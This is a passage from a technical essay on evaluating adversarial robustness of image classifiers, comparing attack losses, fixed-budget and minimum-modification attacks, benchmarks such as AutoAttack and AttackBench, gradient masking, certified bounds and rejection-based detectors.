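Under ℓ∞, FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would not weaken them in exact arithmetic. But if the correct class's logit is 110 higher than its rival's, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then becomes zero as well, so the attack doesn't change the pixels.

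Carlini and Wagner found this problem in networks trained with defensive distillation. The defence divides the logits by a constant, 100 in their tests, during training and removes the division afterwards, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. Their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Attacks using cross-entropy stalled because the defence hid the gradients they needed, although adversarial examples still existed nearby. This is called gradient masking. Restoring the division by 100 made the attack by Szegedy and colleagues work, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

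The choice of loss can greatly change how robust a model appears. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 iterations of PGD with different losses and compared robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy but only 40.07% with the logit margin. The model and the budget were the same, so about half of the robustness measured with cross-entropy was due to the choice of loss.

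Saturation affects targeted and untargeted attacks at different times. An untargeted attack using cross-entropy has a weak gradient at the start, while the model is confident in the correct answer. Once a single wrong class takes nearly all the probability, the gradient approaches that of the logit margin, and the attack can keep increasing the margin. With the same loss, a targeted attack raises the target's probability, so its gradient fades after success, as that probability approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that the target's margin grows quickly and then levels off. Cross-entropy is therefore poorly suited to targeted attacks that seek a high margin.

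The logit margin has drawbacks too. Its gradient jumps when the highest-scoring wrong class changes, so *MMA Training* (2018) replaced it with a smoother loss during training. It also ignores all but two classes, which Yu and colleagues suggest can weaken an attack. On all five of their MNIST models, attacks using the margin loss left robust accuracy 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points higher than attacks using cross-entropy. The margin does not saturate, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits.

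### A loss that ignores the scale

Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, to remove that dependence:

> DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the logit margin of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. The denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. For the earlier example with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and "cat" correct, the DLR is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives −20/30, which is the same value, and adding 100 to each logit also leaves it unchanged. The loss needs at least three classes because a two-class model has no third logit.

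An attack that maximises DLR does not necessarily find the largest logit margin, because the loss measures how far the attack has displaced the correct class relative to the other logits. For example, if the correct class is in second place, doubling the wrong class's lead over both the correct class and the third class leaves the DLR unchanged.

Croce and Hein's averages over the 43 models show how much the loss and the step size each contribute. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD row uses the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

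| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by 1 or 2. DLR and the logit margin were close on average, but on individual models the margin loss could be up to 21% worse and was never more than 5% better. DLR isn't always the best choice. On the model where cross-entropy failed badly, Yu and colleagues measured 45.10% robust accuracy with DLR, about five points higher than with the margin loss. Their remedy, which gave 40.12%, keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor chosen to limit rounding errors.

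APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy, and APGD-DLR are both still standard. *CARD* (2026), for example, evaluates its defence with both as part of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. Researchers also continue to develop stronger white-box attacks, such as *SDM* (2026), which requires a similar amount of computation to earlier ones.

### What "confidence" measures

In the linear example, doubling the logits changed the margin without changing any prediction. Multiplying the weights and biases of a neural network's last layer by 10 has the same effect, turning a margin of 2 into 20. An attack with κ = 20 would accept the example on the rescaled network but reject it on the original.

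Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to κ in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services. They prefer the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes, which they call "scaling-insensitive". The table shows whether that description holds for a model with two classes.

| Logit margin | Probability gap | Probability gap with logits × 10 |
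|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.999999996 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 1 to more than 80 decimal places |

For a margin of 2, the probability gap changes much less than the margin does, as Mao and colleagues intended. But near the boundary, the gap grows about ninefold, almost as much as the margin. At high confidence, the gap is insensitive to scale only because it barely responds to any change in the logits, so it cannot rank examples in that range. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples during iterative FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks and found that the softmax output stayed at 1 while the logits kept growing.

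So κ values from different models are not comparable without normalisation. One option is to express κ as a fraction of the model's typical margin on unaltered inputs. In the linear example, the correct class initially leads by 20, and κ = 10 is half of that. Doubling the logits raises the lead to 40, so κ becomes 20, and reaching that margin takes (40 + 20)/10 = 6 units, the same distance as before. *ML-LOO* does something similar in its mixed-confidence test, drawing κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 so that the adversarial images have about the same range of confidence as the originals. This kind of normalisation corrects for a uniform change of scale, but two networks can also differ in how fast their logits change with distance from the boundary.

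Even on one model, a confident error can mean a high margin for one wrong class or a low rank for the correct class. These are separate goals, and κ controls only the margin. Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on a ResNet-50 network with the same budget and the same 20 steps, changing only the loss. The logit-margin and cross-entropy losses both fooled the network on every image, but the correct class fell to an average rank of 390 out of 1,000 with the margin loss and 753 with cross-entropy. A loss that compares the correct logit with the average of all the logits pushed the correct class to last place every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two common losses favour crossing the nearest boundary quickly over moving far from the correct class.

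### From the boundary to the edge of the budget

For a single input, the two designs produce the same example if an attack solves both problems exactly. Suppose the smallest perturbation with a margin of κ has size ε. Then no perturbation within ε can have a larger margin, because shrinking it slightly would give one smaller than ε that still reached κ. As κ rises from zero, the ideal example starts at the nearest boundary point and moves outwards until its perturbation reaches the full budget. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) defines the point within the budget with the largest logit margin as the "most adversarial example".

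The attack designs give different results across a dataset because inputs start at different distances from the boundary. The table shows the linear classifier applied to three inputs.

| Starting score | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation needed for κ = 10 | Margin reached with ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | −10 (still correct) |

Fixing κ produces examples with the same margin but perturbations of different sizes. Fixing ε instead limits the perturbation size and lets the margin vary, so the most confident errors come from inputs that were already close to the boundary. An average over fixed-ε examples therefore reflects both the effect of the attack and the vulnerability of the inputs.

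Whether a fixed-budget attack is a high-confidence attack also depends on when it stops. If PGD takes steps of 0.25 instead of 1 in the curved example, the label first changes at the sixth step, 1.49 units from the original, with a margin of 0.32. An attack that stops there leaves part of its budget unused and reaches only a small part of the available margin of 1.83. Its example is near the boundary, but the closest error is nearer to the original, at 1.33 units. With steps of length 1, the first success had a margin of 1.52, so the confidence of an early-stopped example depends partly on an arbitrary step size.

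An attacker can turn a fixed-budget method into a minimum-modification attack by searching for the smallest budget ε at which it succeeds. Carlini and Wagner did this with FGSM and iterative FGSM to compare them with their own ℓ∞ attack. Conversely, the "CW-20" attack in *CARD* is a fixed-budget attack despite its name. It maximises Carlini and Wagner's margin loss for 20 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with no distance term to minimise.

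## Measuring worst-case robustness with each kind of attack

Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation of size ε or less. Whether an input counts towards that share depends on one number, the size d* of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. If d* is larger than ε, no allowed perturbation works. Otherwise, the attacker can use that smallest perturbation. Therefore:

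> robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with d* > ε

An input that the model misclassifies without any attack has d* = 0 and never counts as robust. Plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε gives the robustness-perturbation curve, which starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows.

A perfect minimum-modification attack would find d* for every input and so give the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget in one run. A perfect fixed-budget attack would succeed whenever d* is no larger than ε, so each run would give one point on the same curve. Real attacks of both kinds miss some adversarial examples, and the two kinds need different amounts of computation to produce a curve.

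### A curve from five distances

Suppose a model classifies five inputs correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it on those inputs have sizes 0.4, 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.2. Three of these exceed a budget of 1, so robust accuracy at that budget is 60%.

Suppose an evaluator measures the same model with a Carlini-Wagner attack set to κ = 5, and the logit margin grows by 10 for each unit of distance past the boundary. Every example has to move another 0.5 to reach a margin of 5, so the distances become 0.9, 1.4, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.7.

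| Budget ε | True robust accuracy | Apparent robust accuracy with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 20% |

With κ = 5, the same model looks more robust at most budgets. Two models with identical decision boundaries could also get different curves, because a logit margin depends on the scale of the logits.

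The area under the curve equals the average distance, because each of the five inputs raises the curve by a fifth from zero up to its own distance. The area is 1.6 for the true curve and 2.1 for the curve with κ = 5. Some of the benchmarks below use this area as a convenient summary.

The perturbation sizes from a fixed-budget attack cannot be used as these distances. With a budget of 3, such an attack may use all 3 units on an input that needed only 0.4, so its success proves only that d* is at most 3. To plot robust accuracy against budget with a fixed-budget attack, an evaluator has to run it again at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each input. After one run of a minimum-modification attack, the evaluator can read off robust accuracy at any budget, including one chosen later.

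A minimum-modification attack can do better than a fixed-budget attack even at a budget chosen in advance. Pintor and colleagues gave FMN and PGD 1,000 queries each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using two networks and three norms. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled a ResNet18 network on 65.8% of the photographs and PGD on 61.7%. FMN did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. But PGD used a fixed step size, so the result does not show that FMN would beat a stronger fixed-budget attack such as APGD.

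### How close attacks come to the true minimum

Measuring an attack's error requires knowing the true minimum modification, which only an exact method can find. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed it for a small MNIST network with Reluplex, a program that proves or disproves statements about ReLU networks. The network had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of digits correctly. They also trained a second version of the network on adversarial examples.

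They took ten images and targeted all nine wrong digits for each, making 90 cases for each network and norm. In each case, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and then used Reluplex to check whether any input classified as the target digit lay within some smaller distance of the original image. Reluplex either proved that there was none or returned one. Repeating this check at new distances, as in a binary search, located the minimum distance to within 0.001. Many searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

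| Network and norm | Cases finished, out of 90 | Mean Carlini-Wagner distance | Mean true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the average of each case's percentage improvement, so it differs from the change in the mean distances. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six finished ℓ1 cases on the ordinary network. The finished cases are not a random sample, because Reluplex tended to finish where an adversarial example was close. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.042 in the finished cases but 0.063 in all 90.

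Some errors were much larger than average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it. Starting with random steps did not help much. If the attack did poorly on an image for one target digit, it often did poorly for others too, so running it for every target would not necessarily correct the error.

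Even so, the attack gave a good estimate of how much adversarial training helped. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex solved on both networks, the mean true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the mean Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated distances by a similar proportion on both networks, so the error nearly cancelled in the ratio. It would not cancel if a defence made the attack itself work worse. Despite the higher mean, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example closer in seven cases, by 12.8% on average.

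Combining attacks reduces the error in the estimated distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran six attacks plus random noise against nine small networks per dataset, using about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. Compared with the results of an exact solver, MIPVerify, the combined attacks overestimated the true ℓ∞ distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster configuration, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, was nearly as accurate on MNIST and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10.

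The errors were also regular enough that a straight line relating the attack distance to the true distance accounted for about 99% of the variation, so an evaluator could correct for most of the overestimate. But Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the exact solver did not find the optimum. Their largest networks had about 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the images correctly. Nobody can compute the true distances for modern networks, so it is unknown whether attacks come equally close on them.

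### Scoring attacks when the truth is unknown

For larger networks, researchers compare attacks with one another. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any implementation had found, and these distances gave the best available estimate of the model's curve. They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to this estimate:

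> optimality = (A₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ − area under the best curve)

Each area covers budgets from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A₀ is the model's ordinary accuracy multiplied by ε₀, which is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds within that range. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

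In the five-input example, ε₀ and A₀ are both 3.2, and the area under the best curve is 1.6. The attack with κ = 5 gives an area of 2.0, because its last distance is capped at 3.2. Its score is (3.2 − 2.0)/(3.2 − 1.6), or 0.75. An attack that overestimated all five distances by 10% would score 0.94.

To compare the two kinds of attack, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack inside a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the minimum-modification attack DDN and the fixed-budget attack APGD both scored 92.9%, but DDN took 278 seconds and APGD, with its search, took 709. Under ℓ∞, two versions of APGD scored highest, with 97.6% and 97.5%. Minimum-modification attacks scored highest under ℓ1, where PDPGD reached 93.2% to APGD's 90.9%, and under ℓ0, where σ-zero reached 98.4%.

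The choice of software often mattered more than the kind of attack. The original version of APGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code, which used a different loss. One version of Brendel and colleagues' attack found adversarial examples for only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2. Poor software could therefore make a vulnerable model look robust, whichever kind of attack was used.

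An optimality score compares an attack with the others in the test. If all 102 implementations missed the same adversarial example, none would score lower for it. The score therefore shows which attack to prefer, but not how far the best curve lies above the true one.

### Evaluating the whole curve

Different attacks work best on different images, so a good evaluation needs a combination of them. *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Scionis and colleagues released in July 2026, presents a method for choosing that combination. The candidates are seven minimum-modification attacks: FMN, DDN, σ-zero, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA and APGD-min. APGD-min is a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget after each step, much as FMN does. Each attack works under one or more of the four norms and can use up to 1,000 queries per run. All seven can also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and five can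 restart from random points.

A greedy procedure divides the queries among the attacks. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that most raises the average optimality score per extra query. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary.

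An ensemble does not always include the best individual attack. None of the ℓ2 ensembles includes DDN, although it ranks first in AttackBench, presumably because the other attacks already did well on the same images. Under ℓ1, the main FMN run uses only 100 queries, and further steps rarely improved the ensemble's result.

Scionis and colleagues tested the method on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. They built the ensembles on 17 models and held out the other 13 for testing. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles worked about as well on the held-out models.

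Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack as the comparison. It reports robust accuracy at one budget, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines to approximate a curve. The table shows results for the 13 held-out models.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean optimality | Ensemble's mean, 4,000 queries | Ensemble's mean, 12,000 queries | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, 4,000 → 12,000 queries |
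|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 8 → 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 → 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 9 → 10 |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2, where even the smallest ensemble beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. Under ℓ1, the ensemble needed more queries to beat AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, the mean scores differ by only about a third of a point at 12,000 queries. The comparison favours the ensembles somewhat, because the best curve used for scoring comes from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack has no standard ℓ0 version, but the largest ℓ0 ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out model.

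The results were closer at the single budget that AutoAttack normally uses for each norm. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles found robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under ℓ2, on ten under ℓ1 and on only five under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's figures were 0.2 points lower on average. The largest gap under ℓ2 was on an ImageNet model, for which AutoAttack found 20.3% robust accuracy and the ensemble found 15.5%. Minimum-modification attacks can therefore improve on the standard fixed-budget evaluation even at its own budget, but not under ℓ∞, the most widely used norm.

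At a single perturbation budget, AutoAttack used from about 200 queries per image on the weakest models to about 7,000 on the strongest. A single run therefore often used fewer queries than the largest ensemble. A full robustness curve would require an AutoAttack run at each budget, whereas the ensemble would need no additional queries.

The argument for measuring a full curve is that model rankings change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by their AutoAttack results at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves may reflect small differences between models with nearly equal robust accuracy, but others reflect substantial differences. For example, at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another had 58.9%.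 Their curves crossed at larger budgets, and the second model had a slightly larger area under its curve.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance any of the models achieved. They then divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve built from these largest distances. The two models whose curves crossed score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%.

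This index still involves a choice about which budgets matter. Because the area is an average distance, images that need very large perturbations add the most to it, even if no realistic attacker could make such changes. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. The index also depends on the norm, and the model that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 16th under ℓ2.

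### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget suits an evaluation of a particular threat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to state a precise threat model, including the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to check that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows. If a defence is said to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a successful attack on an image within that budget refutes the claim for that image. The attack can stop at its first success, because the evaluator does not need to know whether a change of 3/255 would also have worked.

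A common budget also makes results from different papers comparable. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so anyone can compare a new defence with dozens of earlier ones without rerunning them. However, the comparison depends on one budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares defences using full curves and argues that neither accuracy at one budget nor a median distance fully describes a model.

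*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the usual budget of 8/255, reporting that AutoAttack at this budget changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This criticism matters for systems that may refuse suspicious inputs, but not for measuring the robustness of a classifier that must answer every time.

AutoAttack's results strongly support standardised testing. When Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of PGD. Most of the earlier evaluations had also used fixed budgets, so the lower figures came from better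 attacks rather than a different definition of robustness.

AutoAttack combines fixed-budget and minimum-modification attacks, so these results can't be credited to fixed-budget attacks alone. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, the minimum-modification attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. FAB succeeds only if the perturbation it returns fits within the budget. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

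Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because each sometimes fails badly. The table gives robust accuracy on three of their CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 93.79% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
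| All four combined | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |

On model A, a fixed-budget attack with cross-entropy found almost no adversarial examples, while FAB made the model misclassify every image. On model C, FAB failed on every image that the model had classified correctly. An evaluator using only one of the two kinds of attack would have badly misjudged one of these models.

### Gradient masking

Many such failures come from gradient masking, the problem of hidden gradients that stalled cross-entropy attacks on defensive distillation. It can defeat either kind of attack because both usually follow gradients. The curve is then too high, because a fixed-budget attack overestimates robust accuracy and a minimum-modification attack returns a distance that is too large or finds no adversarial example.

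Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven depended on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They describe three ways a defence can cause the problem. It may include an operation with no useful gradient, such as converting each pixel into a list of yes-or-no values. It may randomly change the input or the network, so that a gradient computed once is misleading the next time. Or it may pass the input through so many steps of computation that the gradient becomes almost zero or enormous.

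Each cause has a remedy. Suppose a defence cleans up an image x before classifying it, using a procedure g that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image g(x) looks much like x, an attacker can run g normally when computing the prediction but treat it as leaving x unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but following it for many steps can still lead to an adversarial example. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If a long computation causes the problem, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the input in terms of other variables for which the gradient behaves normally.

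Randomised defences create another problem for minimum-modification attacks, whose examples lie so close to the boundary that a slight random change in the classifier can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of their main procedure for these defences. On one such model, they measured a robust accuracy of 63% with FAB and 12% with APGD using cross-entropy. High-confidence examples make the evaluation more accurate here because their extra margin helps them fool the classifier as it changes.

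Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who does not. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one is probably not searching properly. The same is true if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. On model C in the table, for instance, Square Attack outperformed all three gradient attacks.

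The robustness-perturbation curve can also reveal a failed search. An attack should succeed more often as the budget grows, and it should always succeed when the perturbation is unlimited, because it could replace the image with one from another class. A curve of measured robust accuracy that levels off above zero therefore indicates that the search failed. Measuring only one point on the curve, such as a robust accuracy of 60%, would not reveal this. Even a curve that reaches zero can still be too high at smaller budgets.

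The benchmarks handle gradient masking differently. RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients are generally non-zero and whose predictions do not involve an optimisation loop, because standard attacks may fail on other models even when those models are no more robust. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. They suggest adding gradient-free attacks, which would fit the same method because it needs only a distance for each image.

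Even with these checks, a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a proof would have to rule out every perturbation within the budget, including those that an untried attack might find.

### Certified lower bounds

A certification method tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. If it succeeds, that distance is a lower bound on d*. An attack gives an upper bound, so the truth lies between them:

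> certified distance ≤ d* ≤ distance found by an attack

The same order holds for robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose a method certifies distances of 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0 for the five inputs from the earlier example. At a budget of 1.8, it proves that 20% of the inputs (one of the five) are robust. The true robust accuracy is 40%, and the attack with κ = 5 gives an estimate of 60%.

Attacks can overestimate robustness because they may miss adversarial examples, while certification methods can underestimate it because they may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Low certified accuracy therefore does not show that a model is vulnerable. Reluplex searches for upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial modification and narrows the range between them. If it runs out of time, the true minimum still lies within the remaining range.

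No efficient method is likely to find the nearest adversarial example in every case, or to prove in every case that an input has no adversarial example within the budget. Marro and Lombardi show that the second problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Attacks can save time by accepting a larger perturbation, and certification methods can save time by accepting a looser bound.

When the bounds are close, little uncertainty remains. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

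Lower bounds also matter for comparing defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can reject a new defence after only 4,000 queries if its curve already lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one, because more queries could only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it even further. To prove that one model is more robust than another at a given budget, its certified accuracy must exceed the other's accuracy under attack. The MNIST model with 93.32% certified accuracy meets this condition against the other eight MNIST models in the study, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of each to 92.83% or less.

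## How detectors and rejection rules change the worst case

So far, the classifier has had to answer every time, but a system may instead refuse a suspicious input or flag it for a person to check. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of a drone that returns to its base when it detects an adversarial input. To succeed against such a system, an attacker needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the system accepts.

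In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines a system as robust on an input x at a budget of ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every other input within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything.

When a system can reject inputs, its worst-case robustness is the distance to the nearest input that it both misclassifies and accepts. If the rejection rule doesn't change the classifier's labels, this distance is never smaller than d*, the distance to the nearest error, and it can be much larger. The measure counts only wrong answers, so an attacker who just wants the system to stop answering could succeed without affecting the score.

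Refusals also make a system less useful when nobody is attacking. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), a paper on detection, describes the usual way to account for this, which is to judge a system by both the quality of its predictions and the share of inputs on which it makes one.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest rule refuses any input whose highest softmax probability is below a threshold. In the earlier linear example, the score starts at 20 and falls by 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. With two classes and a threshold of 0.95, the system refuses any input whose logit margin is below ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

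| ℓ2 distance moved | Score g | Predicted class | Its probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | correct | 0.993 | accepts |
| 3.8 | 1 | correct | 0.73 | refuses |
| 4.08 | −0.4 | wrong | 0.60 | refuses |
| 4.6 | −3 | wrong | 0.953 | accepts |
| 6 | −10 | wrong | 0.99995 | accepts |

The nearest error is still 4 units away, but the nearest accepted error is (20 + 2.94)/5 = 4.59 units away. The third row is the example that *DeepFool* would return, and the system rejects it. An evaluator who used only minimum-modification attacks would see the system reject every example and might conclude that it was safe, even though there is an accepted error 0.59 units farther away.

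Raising the threshold to 0.999 moves the nearest accepted error to 5.38 units, but the system then also rejects every correctly classified input within 1.38 units of the boundary. As with κ, the benefit depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits would halve the 0.59 units that the 0.95 threshold adds.

### Training confidence to fall away from the data

In the linear example, confidence in the wrong class keeps rising with distance, so a threshold only delays the attacker. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident in the correct class throughout the budget, and they suggest that this behaviour is hard to extend beyond the budget in any sensible way. Their method, CCAT, gives the network a different target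 for each adversarial training example:

> target = λ × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability on every class)
> where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 when it uses half. Unaltered images make up half of each training batch, so the network still learns to be confident about them. The refusal threshold is set so that the system accepts 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

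PGD with cross-entropy can miss errors in a network trained with CCAT. It lowers the probability of the correct class, and can do so by reaching a point where all ten classes have a probability of about 0.1. The system rejects that point, but it may accept a misclassified one elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues therefore used attacks that maximise the highest probability among the wrong classes. They ran several attacks with many restarts and kept the most confident error for each image.

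On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the best single attack run gave CCAT an error rate of 23.6%, and all the runs together gave 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The best single run therefore found nearly all of the ordinary network's errors but missed a large share of CCAT's.

The table compares the two networks, which were both trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03 and can both reject inputs. The error rate covers only images for which the attacker can find a version within the budget that the network accepts. It is the share of those images that the network misclassifies.

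| Attack and budget | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT helped most against attacks in norms it had not been trained on. It also made fewer mistakes than ordinary adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with an error rate of 10.1% against 16.6% before any inputs were rejected. But on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse against the attack used to train both networks, and it failed almost completely when the ℓ∞ budget doubled. The rejection threshold alone achieved very little, since a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with the same rejection rule had an error rate of 100% at the smaller ℓ∞ budget.

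### Voting over noisy copies

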